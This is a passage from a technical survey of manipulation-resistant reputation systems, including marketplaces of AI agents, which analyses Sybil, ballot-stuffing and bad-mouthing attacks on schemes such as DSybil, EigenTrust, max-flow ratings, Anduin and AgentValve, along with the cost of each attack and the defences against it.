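4. If an item turns out to be bad, its voters' trust halves.

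Nobody gains trust by voting for a good item that had already reached the threshold. The user would have chosen it anyway, so rewarding extra votes would let false accounts collect trust without helping the user.

The expected number of bad items the user takes is at most

(1 + 2p) / (p × f) × D × log₂(4 × (W + M))

with the logarithm rounded up. Here p is the share of good items, W is the largest number of honest votes on any item and M the largest number of false ones. D is the number of honest voters with the user's taste who are needed to cover a share f of the good items between them.

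If p is 0.5, f is 0.6, D is 5, and W and M are both 1,000, the bound is 433 bad items. If M rises to ten billion, the bound is 1,200. Increasing the false votes ten-million-fold less than triples the bound, but even 433 bad purchases is a lot for most buyers.

The bound depends heavily on a few very active honest voters. In a year of data from the news site Digg, with 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories, fewer than five voters could cover 60% of the stories, even if only one user in a hundred shared the reader's taste. If everyone had voted equally often, at least 240 voters would have been needed. DSybil would therefore work poorly in a market where each honest customer reports on only a few providers.

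From the Digg data, Yu, Shi and colleagues calculated that about 12% of DSybil's recommendations would be bad if each story received ten billion false votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to 4% if the user had been using DSybil for a month before the attack.

They also showed that some seemingly harmless changes would make losses grow in proportion to M instead of its logarithm. This would happen if trust grew by addition instead of doubling, or if voters gained trust for items above the threshold. A trial period for new accounts doesn't help either. A liar can vote correctly ten times and then cheat, and the ten correct votes benefit nobody because the system ignores votes during the trial.

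DSybil tolerates an endless supply of accounts over time, which seems to contradict Resnick and Sami's proof. But its losses still depend on M, the maximum number of false votes on any one item, so the operator has to limit M. Yu, Shi and colleagues suggest that once an item gets about a billion votes, each account should have to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. Casting ten billion false votes would then require roughly a million hijacked computers.

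### Learning as a community

These methods assume that the evaluator hears from the same witnesses repeatedly, but in a large market it may rarely meet the same witness twice. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol in which the honest users learn together, even if most users are manipulators.

A central planner keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users should deal with each other. Every probability starts at 1. After each deal, the users report what they gained or lost. A learning algorithm then suggests which pairs to separate and which to bring together, and the planner adjusts the probabilities slightly in that direction. Over many adjustments, groups of users who do well together become separated from those who exploit them.

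The protocol's result falls short of what the honest users would have earned by dealing only with one another by at most a constant times

ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

where N is the number of users, T the number of proposed deals and ρ the largest gain or loss in one deal. If a share α of users is honest and there are k deals per user, the average honest user loses on the order of ρ × k^(2/3) / α. This doesn't depend on the size of the community, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system.

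The protocol needs many more interactions when honest users are few. Christiano's main example is a community whose members do one another favors, each of which on average helps the recipient slightly more than it burdens the giver. The benefit from dealing with honest users grows like α × k, where α is the honest share and k is the number of deals, so it exceeds the loss only once k is greater than some constant divided by α^6. Halving the honest share from 60% to 30% therefore multiplies by 64 the number of deals needed for the guarantee to be worth anything. Christiano estimates that the protocol might need tens of thousands of interactions per user in plausible settings, though better analysis could perhaps reduce this to hundreds.

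The assumptions are also demanding. Users need verifiable identities, honest users must report their results truthfully, and deals must happen one at a time. Both sides must expect equal benefits from a deal, unless they can pay each other to even them out or one side is a fixed resource such as a film. The protocol decides whether to accept a proposed deal but doesn't find the best of several providers. Christiano also notes that the bounds are too weak to discourage someone from creating many fake users.

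Work on multi-armed bandits deals with choosing the best provider. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option it picked. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2021) studied n honest agents who share tips about the best of K options with m malicious ones. Each honest agent tests the tips it receives and temporarily stops listening to any agent whose tip doesn't hold up. Its losses over T rounds grow like

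(m + K/n) × log(T)

instead of K × log(T) for an agent that learns alone. With 30 honest agents, 70 malicious ones and 1,000 providers, the first factor is about 103 instead of 1,000, so listening to others is worthwhile although most of them lie. With only 50 providers it is about 72 instead of 50, and the guarantee gives no reason to listen. What counts here is how the number of liars compares with the number of providers, because testing a bad tip costs about as much as testing a provider at random.

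### Late, missing and expensive outcomes

Weighted majority copes well with a witness that tells the truth for a long time and then lies. Weights never rise, so a truthful period can't lift the witness above its starting weight, and five wrong reports cut that weight to 1/32. TRAVOS, by contrast, still gave such a witness an accuracy of 0.73 in the earlier example. In Parhizkar and colleagues' tests, this kind of camouflage hardly changed the failure rate of any method. A witness that tells the truth about some providers and lies about others is more dangerous, as the ACT experiment and the selective attacks show.

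If the evaluator makes ten more purchases before it learns how the first one went, it can repeat the same mistake ten times. It can still guarantee a limit on its mistakes by rotating through 11 separate sets of weights, so that the result of each set's last purchase arrives before that set is used again. With 100 witnesses, one of whom is always right, the limit rises from 16 mistakes to 176. Losses in Christiano's protocol also grow with delay, at least in proportion to the number of deals in progress at once.

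The evaluator never sees some outcomes, including those of the providers it avoided. Others may take years to appear, as when a customer pays for a security audit and doesn't know whether the auditor missed something. For such services, the evaluator has no outcomes to learn from unless someone deliberately checks the work.

New accounts can defeat weighted majority if each starts with a weight of 1. An attacker who opens 99 accounts before every purchase can outvote one honest witness every time. This costs about 27 cents per mistake at the median price of a report on the Base blockchain. ITEA gives newcomers the average weight. When dishonest witnesses kept returning under new names, its failure rate in the test with false praise for bad providers rose from 0.23 to 0.55. The influence limiter and DSybil prevent this by starting newcomers at or near zero.

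Large single orders are the hardest case. Before the first outcome all weights are equal, so the evaluator's first decision is an ordinary majority vote. A company that places one large order a year could follow the method correctly and still choose badly for 16 years in a row. Practicing on small orders doesn't help, because liars can report truthfully about those and lie about the large one. They can choose when to mislead the evaluator, although the mistake bound limits how often they succeed. An evaluator can guard against this by measuring influence in money. A witness whose advice has saved the evaluator $2 on freight queries could then put at most $2 plus a small allowance at risk on a $10,000 shipment, so the evaluator would rely almost entirely on other evidence for that order.

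## Tracing trust from parties already known

For a large first order, some of the other evidence can come from parties the evaluator already deals with. A company that has never used a carrier may have a customs agent it has trusted for years, and the agent may know the carrier or know someone who does. Reputation systems can follow such connections over several steps by treating the market as a graph, where each account is a point with links to the accounts it has rated well or paid. An attacker can add any number of accounts to this graph but can't create links from honest accounts to its own without persuading or paying someone.

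### Copying the whole market

Many reputation functions are symmetric, meaning an account's score depends only on the pattern of links around it, so renaming the accounts doesn't change the scores. The pooled beta score and PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, are both symmetric. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function can withstand Sybil attacks.

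The proof starts with a market in which a good provider outranks a fraudulent one. The owner of the fraudulent provider creates a copy of every account in the market and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals did. The graph now has two identical halves. Swapping every account with its copy would leave the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give the good provider and its copy the same score. The attacker therefore owns an account that ties with the provider that used to outrank the fraudulent one. With 99 copies of the market, the good provider would be one of 100 accounts with the same score.

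An attacker could duplicate all the feedback on the Base blockchain for about $330 at the median price of a report, plus the cost of registering the copied agents. A full copy may not be necessary. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, which says that for every symmetric function there are cases where one extra account improves the attacker's rank.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring trust outwards from its own account. The attacker can copy that account too, but the evaluator knows which one is its own, and no link leads from it into the copied market. PathRank ranks accounts by the length of the shortest trust path from the starting account. An attacker's new accounts are reachable only through links that honest accounts have given the attacker, so none of them can be closer than the attacker already was. The attacker can cut off accounts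 that depend on it for their path, but those were already farther away than the attacker. Loiseau lists PathRank as safe against Sybil attacks on both scores and ranks.

The drawback is that PathRank ignores everything except the best path, so a provider that twenty trusted parties recommend may rank no higher than one with a single recommendation. In *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, Tang (2008) found that systems that use more of the information in the graph tend to be easier to manipulate. At one extreme, a system that gives everyone the same score is impossible to manipulate but useless. Tang proposed blending two systems with an adjustable weight, so an operator can choose how much protection to give up for better information.

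### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where the danger was downloading a fake or infected file. It computes a single network-wide score for each account, but starts from a short list of accounts the operator already trusts, such as those of the network's founders.

Each account i first counts its satisfactory downloads from account j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, so that its trust in others adds up to 1. The result, c(i, j), is the share of i's trust that goes to j. The network then updates every score repeatedly:

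new score of j = (1 − a) × sum over i of (c(i, j) × score of i) + a × p(j)

Here p(j) is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted accounts if j is one of them, and 0 otherwise. The constant a sets how much of the total trust returns to the pre-trusted accounts in each round. The scores always add up to 1.

In a network of ten accounts, A, B and C are honest and the other seven collude. The operator trusts A in advance, and a is 0.2. A divides its trust equally between B and C, and B divides its trust equally between A and C. C gives 40% each to A and B, and the other 20% to a colluder that has deceived it. The colluders trust only one another. All the trust starts with A.

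| Round | A | B | C | Seven colluders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Final | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In the second round, for example, the colluders receive 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.064 from C. In the third they keep 80% of this and receive another 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.24, which makes 0.09. Their total settles where the trust coming in from C balances what the formula sends back to A:

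colluders' total = (1 − a) / a × trust that honest accounts give them

This is 4 × 0.2 × 0.23, or 0.19. The formula doesn't include the number of colluders, so seven thousand would share the same 0.19. They can route it so that one account gets as much as 0.10, which is still less than half of B's score.

This result depends on the pre-trusted account. If p gave each of the ten accounts 0.1, the function would be symmetric and the colluders would hold 0.77 of the trust. If a were 0, the colluders would eventually hold all of it, because trust enters their group through C and never leaves.

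A corrupted pre-trusted account is therefore dangerous. If A gives all its trust to the colluders, they end up with 0.80, A keeps 0.20, and B and C get nothing. If B is also pre-trusted and only A is corrupted, the colluders still get 0.68, because B and C continue to pass trust to A. Even if B and C notice and stop trusting A, the colluders keep 0.53 until the operator removes A from the pre-trusted list.

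EigenTrust also uses the same score for how well an account serves others and how far to believe its ratings. An account that supplies good files can therefore pass on its trust to accomplices that supply bad ones. Because the scores add up to 1, they show an account's share of all trust and not its reliability, so an honest account in a network of a million will have a tiny score. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) describes a related metric that gives absolute values, which an evaluator can compare with a fixed threshold.

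### Maximum flow

Another way to limit an attacker is to give each link a capacity, such as the amount of money one party would risk on another's word. The evaluator's trust in a provider is then the largest flow the network can carry from the evaluator to the provider, as if the links were water pipes.

Suppose the evaluator trusts two warehouses up to $10 each. A dishonest carrier has persuaded one warehouse to trust it up to $3 and the other up to $2. The carrier's score is $5, because all trust reaching it must pass through those two links. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow between two accounts equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate them. The links from honest to dishonest accounts form such a set, so no dishonest account can score above their combined capacity. The carrier therefore can't get any of its accounts above $5 by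 opening more accounts and giving them large links.

Loiseau points out that this protects scores but not ranks. An attacker can't raise its own score, but it can sometimes overtake a rival by lowering the rival's. Suppose the evaluator has a $5 link to the attacker and a $3 link to a rival, and the attacker has a $4 link to the same rival. The rival scores $7 and the attacker $5. If the attacker withdraws its link, the rival drops to $3 and falls behind. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that maximum flow protects both scores and ranks, which this example contradicts.

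Stannat and colleagues are right, however, that the limit has another weakness, because it applies to each account separately and not to all of an attacker's accounts together. If the dishonest carrier passes its $5 of trust on to ten accounts of its own, each scores $5. An evaluator that places a $5 order with each could lose $50. A system that uses maximum flow to decide how much to pay must therefore also track the capacity that earlier payments have used.

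### Anduin

Trust ratings are rare in markets for AI agents, but payments are plentiful. Ramji, Zeng and their colleagues built Anduin to infer trust from payments that buyers have already made over x402. An agent looking for a new freight service checks which other services the customers of its trusted providers pay for, so nobody has to write a report.

Ramji and colleagues draw a graph with buyers on one side and providers on the other. A link between a buyer and a provider has a weight equal to what the buyer paid that provider over the past 90 days. A party that both buys and sells appears once on each side. For the buyer who wants a recommendation, three groups matter:

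- known providers, which the buyer has already paid
- co-users, the other buyers that have paid at least one of those known providers
- candidates, the providers that co-users have paid and the buyer hasn't

Every recommendation follows three links, from the buyer to a known provider, from that provider to another of its users, and from that user to a candidate.

The attacker in this model can open any number of accounts and send money between them for only the transaction fee. A payment to anyone else costs it the full amount. The attacker can't forge payments by the buyer, and Ramji and colleagues assume it doesn't own any of the buyer's known providers.

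Three simple ratings fail under these conditions. Counting a provider's buyers fails because an owner can pay itself from its own wallets. Adding up what co-users spend at a candidate fails because an attacker can make a tiny payment to a known provider from a false account, then use that account to send any amount of its own money to its own provider. Counting co-users is only slightly harder to cheat, since each false co-user needs just one tiny payment to a known provider and another to the attacker's.

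Anduin offers three ratings based on flow. The first is the maximum flow from the buyer to the candidate over all the three-link routes, with each link's weight as its capacity. The second treats every co-user separately, so that they don't compete for the buyer's capacity:

bridge of a co-user = sum over known providers of min(buyer's payments, co-user's payments)

summed rating = sum over co-users of min(bridge, co-user's payments to the candidate)

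The third, the amplified rating, is also a maximum flow, computed after multiplying the capacity of the buyer's link to each known provider by the number of co-users who have paid both that provider and the candidate.

In an example from Ramji and colleagues, the buyer has paid $4 to the one known provider. One co-user has paid $8 to this provider and $8 to the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. Under the first rating, the buyer's $4 link limits the flow, so the candidate's rating is 4. Under the second, the first co-user contributes min(4, 8) = 4 and the second contributes 1, so the rating is 5. The third doubles the buyer's link to $8 because two co-users have paid both parties. The co-users' links can carry $9 in total, so the buyer's link is still the limit and the rating is 8.

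### What it costs to fake an Anduin rating

None of the three ratings can give a fake provider more than m, the total the attacker has paid to providers outside its own accounts, no matter how many accounts it splits the money among. If only the attacker's accounts have paid the fake provider, every route to it has to pass from a known provider to one of those accounts. The total capacity of these links is what the accounts have paid the known providers, which is at most m, so the maximum flow can't exceed m. The amplified rating enlarges only the buyer's links, so the same limit holds. In the summed rating, each false co-user contributes at most its bridge, which is at most what it paid to known providers, so the total is again at most m.

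The proof assumes that no honest co-user has paid the fake provider. Ramji and colleagues justify this by saying that such a payment would reflect genuine service, but it might also reflect a successful fraud. If a co-user pays $5 to a known provider and then loses $5 to a fraudulent one, the lost payment counts as a recommendation to other buyers. The fraudulent provider will find it harder to get repeat purchases, but its rating from that payment remains until the payment drops out of the 90-day window.

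The other assumption matters even more, and the three ratings fail differently without it. An attacker can become a known provider by selling something cheap that works. Suppose the buyer has paid it $1. The attacker then opens 100 accounts, and each pays $1 to this provider and $1 to a new fraudulent one. The attacker keeps all the money, and the 200 fees come to about $3.40 at the average Ramji and colleagues measured. The fraudulent provider's maximum-flow rating is only 1, because the buyer's own link limits it, but its summed and amplified ratings are both 100. More accounts would raise those two ratings without limit, so they offer no protection once a single known provider is dishonest.

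### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues used payments from the 90 days up to June 21, 2026, to try to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. The data covered 136,646 buyers, but only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. Of these, 813 first paid a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. A buyer had 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would rarely be right.

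The researchers then added a fake provider and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to move it to the top, or into the top 25, of all 813 buyers' lists.

| Rating | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
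| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as counting co-users, but taking first place costs an attacker 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, equals 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. A place in the top 25 costs only 11 times as much as it does when counting co-users. Counting all buyers looks secure for first place only because one provider had an enormous number of payments, and an attacker could still reach the top ten for $848.

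Plain maximum flow ranks badly because, for 78% of buyers, many candidates reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending and tie. It is the safest of the three ratings against a dishonest known provider but by far the least useful, as Tang's trade-off would suggest.

The test measures what buyers chose next, and their choices aren't evidence of good service. Many may have picked a provider because it was popular or near the top of a directory, so a rating that recommends a poor but popular service still counts as correct. The 813 buyers are also fewer than 1% of those in the data and are unusually active. The results show that Anduin predicts behavior about as well as a simpler method and is harder to manipulate, but not how often it would lead a buyer to a bad provider.

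Averages over all buyers also don't show how cheaply an attacker can reach a valuable one. The biggest spender had paid $12,612 over the 90 days, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291 under the amplified rating. That is far more than the $1.86 it costs when the system counts co-users, but it is worth paying if one fraudulent order would bring in $1,000. The attacker might also recover some of the $291 by using the real services it buys.

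Ramji and colleagues tested a variant that counts the different days on which a buyer paid a provider. It ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, the best result of all. It might also be harder to fake, because an attacker would have to keep up its payments for weeks. Ramji and colleagues left the variant out of their cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting.

### AgentValve and the money at risk

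Anduin makes a good rating expensive but lets the buyer choose the size of the next order. *AgentValve*, published in October 2026, limits order size. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 system for online marketplaces that used maximum flow to determine whether a purchase was safe.

In AgentValve, each link has a capacity in money, and a program on a blockchain approves a payment only if the buyer can show paths to the provider with enough free capacity. The program then reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

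- After good feedback, the program releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, worth the amount of the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it only releases the capacity.
- After bad feedback, it removes the reserved capacity permanently.

The reservations solve the problem that Stannat and colleagues raised, because all the attacker's accounts now draw on the same links. If honest agents have two links of $10 each to dishonest ones, they can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. In simulations, attackers added up to 10,000 false accounts behind a fixed set of links. With 10,000 accounts, a system that scaled payments to total good feedback approved 10,000 times as much money for the attackers as it had with one account, while AgentValve approved the same amount as before.

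This limits the loss at any one moment, but not over time. If customers don't recognize a fraud before the deadline, the program releases the capacity, and the attacker can take another $20. Services whose outcomes appear late, such as security audits, are especially exposed. An attacker can also raise the limit by behaving well. Ten satisfactory purchases at $1 create a $10 link, which the attacker can then exploit with a single fraudulent order. Building that link requires real sales, so camouflage costs more here than in a system of free ratings.

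A malicious buyer can bad-mouth others by paying for something through a chain of honest agents and then leaving bad feedback, which destroys capacity along the whole chain. The buyer first needs links into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest providers. If a path can have at most H links, each dollar paid to honest agents lets attackers destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents, or $9 if the limit is ten links. Refunds could make the attack cheaper because they return the money but leave the capacity in place.

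This protection also blocks some honest payments. AgentValve tested 100 payments on a trust graph of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions. With up to ten links per path and eight paths per payment, half succeeded. Another 44 were larger than the network could carry by any route. In a denser artificial network with 8,192 accounts, all the test payments succeeded under the same limits. The present market may have too few links for this approach to work well.

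Approving an ordinary payment over a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, which is too much to check every one-cent freight query this way. An agent could instead use AgentValve for occasional large orders, where a limit on losses is worth more.

### Newcomers without links

A buyer that has paid nobody has no known providers, so Anduin can't recommend anything to it. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a curated list, and one purchase is enough to produce the first recommendations, though these depend entirely on that provider's other customers. Anduin also can't recommend a new provider until a co-user tries it. About 9% of the 813 buyers chose a provider that already had customers but that no route in the graph led to, so no rating based on the graph could have recommended it.

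AgentValve charges new providers for entry. Its operators choose honest accounts called TrustRoots, and a new provider can buy a link from one of them for a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A fraudulent provider that pays $10 to join can put $10 of honest agents' money at risk, so it can profit from the link only by using it more than once. An honest provider pays the same $10 and has to earn it back through later sales. New buyers can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot without paying for a link.

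### Deceived friends and powerful founders

All these methods allow a dishonest majority as long as honest parties have few links to it, so the natural attack is to trick honest parties into making such links. In the EigenTrust example, C's mistake gave the colluders 0.19 of all trust. If C had given the colluders half its trust instead of a fifth, and split the rest equally between A and B, the colluders would have received 0.36.

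*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a family of defenses for social networks, including SybilGuard and SybilRank. These defenses start short random walks from honest accounts, and all rely on few of the walks reaching the attacker's region. Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of a network defeat such defenses. Honest newcomers are also at the edge, and they too have few links.

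The assumption is more plausible for some links than for others. Someone who would have to cover a friend's debts probably chooses friends carefully. An agent that buys a one-cent query from an unknown service creates a payment link with little scrutiny, and a program that buys from hundreds of services a day may create many bad links. An evaluator can reduce the risk by counting only providers it has used repeatedly and whose work it has checked. This leaves fewer routes, so the evaluator can reach fewer good providers.

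The choice of starting points also gives some parties power over everyone else. Whoever picks EigenTrust's pre-trusted accounts influences every score in the network, and Stannat and colleagues note that this prevents the system from being fully decentralized. Raising a protects the scores better but concentrates trust further. In the ten-account example, raising a to 0.5 reduces the colluders' total from 0.19 to 0.04 and increases A's score from 0.36 to 0.58. AgentValve's TrustRoots have similar power because they control the first links into the network, and the proof of AgentValve's limit assumes that all of them are honest.

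Anduin avoids a central list by letting each buyer start from its own providers, so a corrupted provider misleads only the buyers who use it. But thousands of buyers may start from the same popular provider, and an attacker that bought it would gain the same kind of influence as a corrupted founder. No operator could remove the provider.

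## Requiring proof, payment or audits behind a report

A buyer without trusted contacts has no starting point for tracing trust, but the operator of a reputation system can still make false reports harder to file. It can require proof of purchase, charge for reports, limit each owner to one vote, or pay someone to check the providers' work. Robot teams can also use the information about a sender contained in the radio signal that carries its message.

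### What a receipt proves

Suppose a registry accepts a report on the freight service only if the witness attaches a receipt. If payments are on a public ledger, the registry can check four things:

1. The payment went through.
2. It came from the witness's account.
3. It went to the provider's payout address.
4. No earlier report has used the same payment.

The ERC-8004 identity registry stores the payout address that the third check needs, but the standard doesn't require receipts or verify them. The third check can also be ambiguous when agents share a payout wallet. Xiong and colleagues could match a payment to an agent only if no other agent held the same wallet at the time, so they excluded the other payments.

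A valid receipt proves that money moved from one account to another, but not that the accounts have different owners, that the service delivered anything, or that the report is true. A task record proves even less if the witness writes it, because anyone can type in a task number. A record signed by the provider is better evidence that the task took place, but the provider can refuse to sign for customers who got wrong prices. A ledger payment avoids this problem because the buyer can point to it without the provider's help.

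Receipts protect expensive services quite well against bad-mouthing but hardly at all against ballot-stuffing, because an owner can buy from itself. The owner of the freight service can open seven wallets, use each to buy one query and file seven reports with valid receipts. It gets back the cent it pays for each query. At the average payment fee in the Anduin data, about 1.7 cents, and the median cost of a report on the Base blockchain, the seven reports cost 14 cents, instead of 2 cents without receipts. They would still cost the owner 14 cents if the service charged $100 per query, but a rival who wanted to file seven bad reports would have to pay the victim $700.

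A marketplace that keeps a commission narrows this gap. At 5%, each false purchase of a $100 service costs the service's owner $5. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to larger payments as one option, but this also needs a commission, because without one the owner can pay itself any amount and lose nothing.

Strict rules also exclude honest witnesses who used a free service or paid from another wallet. If a registry can't require evidence yet, Xiong and colleagues recommend that it at least show how many reports have evidence and how many don't. Receipts on a public ledger also reduce privacy, because they show competitors what a company buys and the provider which customer complained. A market could instead give each buyer an anonymous token that allows one report per purchase, but then everyone has to trust the market not to issue extra tokens.

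### Fees and deposits

A fee works if false reports cost more than the higher score brings in. Suppose a provider has 20 ratings with an average of 80 out of 100, and an average of 90 would bring it 100 extra orders at a profit of 50 cents each. By the formula from the section on the registries, it needs 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 false ratings of 100. The gain is $50, so the break-even fee is

gain / number of false reports = $50 / 20 = $2.50

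At the median cost on Base, the 20 reports cost about 5 cents, and the attack returns more than 900 times its cost. A fee above $2.50 would stop it, but few honest customers would pay that much to report on a one-cent query. Honest witnesses usually gain nothing from the provider's score, so a fee discourages them first and can raise the share of liars among the remaining witnesses.

A refundable deposit is easier on honest witnesses. Suppose the operator audits one report in ten and keeps the deposit if the report was false. The expected loss per false report is a tenth of the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed $25, and the attacker has to tie up more than $500. An honest witness gets the $25 back unless an audit wrongly finds the report false. If that happens in 2% of audits of honest reports, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × $25, or 5 cents. That is five times the price of the query,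 but the operator could offset it with a reward of about 51 cents for each report that an audit confirms.

No single amount suits every provider. In Xiong and colleagues' data from Base, agents had received a mean of $16.74 in payments, about 24 times the median. They recommend that the cost of influence grow with the value the score controls. At the same audit rate, deterring a $10,000 fraud that needs only one false report would require a $100,000 deposit.

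The operator also needs a reliable way to decide which reports are false. If witnesses vote on it, seven liars can outvote three honest witnesses and take their deposits. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that is partly vulnerable to this problem, a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. Before a new model can rank answers, it has to complete test requests in every field it claims to cover and stake its reputation. Each extra identity has to repeat the tests, so the computing they require is a barrier to entry.

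Such tests filter out incompetent participants, but a capable liar can pass them. The network also bases a model's weight partly on its agreement with the consensus. If liars form that consensus, this rewards them and penalizes honest models.

### One vote per owner

A limit per owner makes extra accounts useless only if someone can determine which accounts share an owner. The registry's ownership records aren't enough for this. Xiong and colleagues found an Olas platform contract that held 605 agent identities for 605 different services. An account linked to another platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address. A cap per registered owner would treat the 605 services as one voter and the 6,909 addresses as separate voters, even if one person controls them all. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so an owner can sell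 one together with its record.

Grouping accounts by a common funder can put strangers in the same group if they use the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues suggest verified identity as another way to group accounts. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account in the owner's funding group.

To verify an identity, an issuer checks something that is hard to obtain twice, such as a passport, a company registration or a biometric scan, and confirms that it hasn't already issued a credential to the same person. This excludes people without documents, people in countries the issuer doesn't serve, and programs without an identifiable owner. Witnesses who fear retaliation may also stay away, even if only the issuer learns their names. On Moltbook, counting only human-verified agents would have excluded about 93% of the agents listed at the end of April 2026, regardless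 of whether they were honest.

These exclusions can undo the benefit. Suppose 30 honest witnesses face 70 false accounts that belong to five people. If everyone completes the identity check, honest witnesses outnumber liars 30 to 5. If all five liars complete it but only a tenth of the honest witnesses do, liars outnumber honest witnesses 5 to 3. In that case, an honest majority requires more than a sixth of the honest witnesses to complete the check.

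Liars can also pay to use other people's identities. If a verified identity costs $5 to rent, the 20 false ratings in the earlier example cost $100 and the attack loses money. The same limit would barely matter against a $10,000 fraud. It also has no effect on separate liars, such as seven real competitors who each file one false report.

### Audits when most raters are unreliable

An audit compares a report with the provider's work, so it can expose even a liar who has a valid receipt and only one account. The section on what reports alone cannot settle showed that a few trusted checks can be used to find the right answer in a short list of candidates. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated how many checks are enough when most raters may be malicious.

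In the basic version of their model, n raters judge n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least a share α of the raters is reliable, which means that their errors are independent and their ratings match the manager's on average. The others can collude and know how the reliable raters behave. Each rater judges up to k randomly assigned items, and the manager judges k₀ random items. The aim is to find the best share β of all items. With a probability of at least 99%, the method picks a set whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set, as long as

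k ≥ C₁ / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

k₀ ≥ C₂ × ln(1/(αβε)) / (β × ε²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

Neither number depends on n. When fewer raters are reliable, the extra work falls mainly on the raters. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, reducing α from 0.6 to 0.3 multiplies each rater's minimum by eight but raises the manager's by only about a quarter. Without the constants, the minimums at α = 0.3 are about 175 checks by the manager and 46,000 ratings from each rater, the latter far more than real customers would provide. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of ratings can probably be reduced, whereas the manager's share of the work is already close to the minimum.

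Because raters have almost no items in common, the method estimates a full list of the best items for every rater, while requiring that the lists as a whole follow a limited number of patterns. The reliable raters' lists should then be similar. The method then scores each list against the manager's ratings, averages the αn lists that score highest, and turns the result into a final selection. Each list can name only a share β of the items. Without this limit, a spammer who praised a random half of all items would have more influence than honest raters who praise only a tenth.

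Reliable raters can be stricter or more lenient than the manager, as long as they tend to rate clearly better items higher. If ratings are either good or bad and a reliable rater agrees with the manager only 60% of the time, the guaranteed gap in quality is three times as large as when ratings match the manager's on average.

### How many checks separate two groups

Choosing between two known groups takes far fewer checks. Suppose 30 witnesses and a rival group of 70 have each labeled 1,000 providers good or bad, and the groups disagree about 200 of them. The honest group is right about 90% of the disputed providers, and an audit gives the correct answer 90% of the time. An audit of a disputed provider then supports the honest group with probability

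0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

because the audit and the group can also agree by both being wrong. The operator audits an odd number of disputed providers and believes the group that most audits support.

| Audits of disputed providers | Probability of choosing the honest group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 11 | 99% |

The sizes of the groups don't matter, so the result would be the same with 30 honest witnesses and 70,000 liars. If the operator picks from all 1,000 providers, it needs about 55 audits to get 11 disputed providers on average. The difference is larger when liars use camouflage. If the groups disagree about only 1% of providers, an operator that picks from the whole market needs 299 audits for a 95% chance of auditing even one disputed provider.

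The operator should choose at random which disputed providers to audit and keep the choice secret until the reports are in. If the liars can predict which providers it will audit, they can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. Eleven audits of freight prices may cost only a few cents, while eleven security audits could cost more than the operator earns.

### Radio signals in robot teams

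Robots that share information by radio face a similar problem when one robot poses as many. The receiver can measure how strongly a signal arrives from each direction. Messages from the same transmitter have very similar patterns, so a match between supposedly different robots suggests a Sybil attack. The receiver converts the comparison into a trust value between 0 and 1, with low values for senders that appear to be duplicates. This value doesn't depend on the messages' content, so a majority of false messages can't change it.

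Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, applied such values to consensus, in which agents agree on a number by repeatedly averaging their own with their neighbors'. According to a classical result, honest agents can always agree only if the malicious ones number less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate paths between agents. Yemini and colleagues instead let each agent keep a running total for every neighbor:

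total = sum of (trust value − 1/2) over all observations

An agent averages in values only from neighbors whose total is currently zero or more. If trust values average above 1/2 for honest neighbors and below 1/2 for malicious ones, the honest agents eventually classify everyone correctly and agree on a number, however many malicious agents there are. This also requires that the honest agents form a connected network among themselves and that the observations be independent. Yemini and colleagues note that independence may fail if the robots and their surroundings stay completely still.

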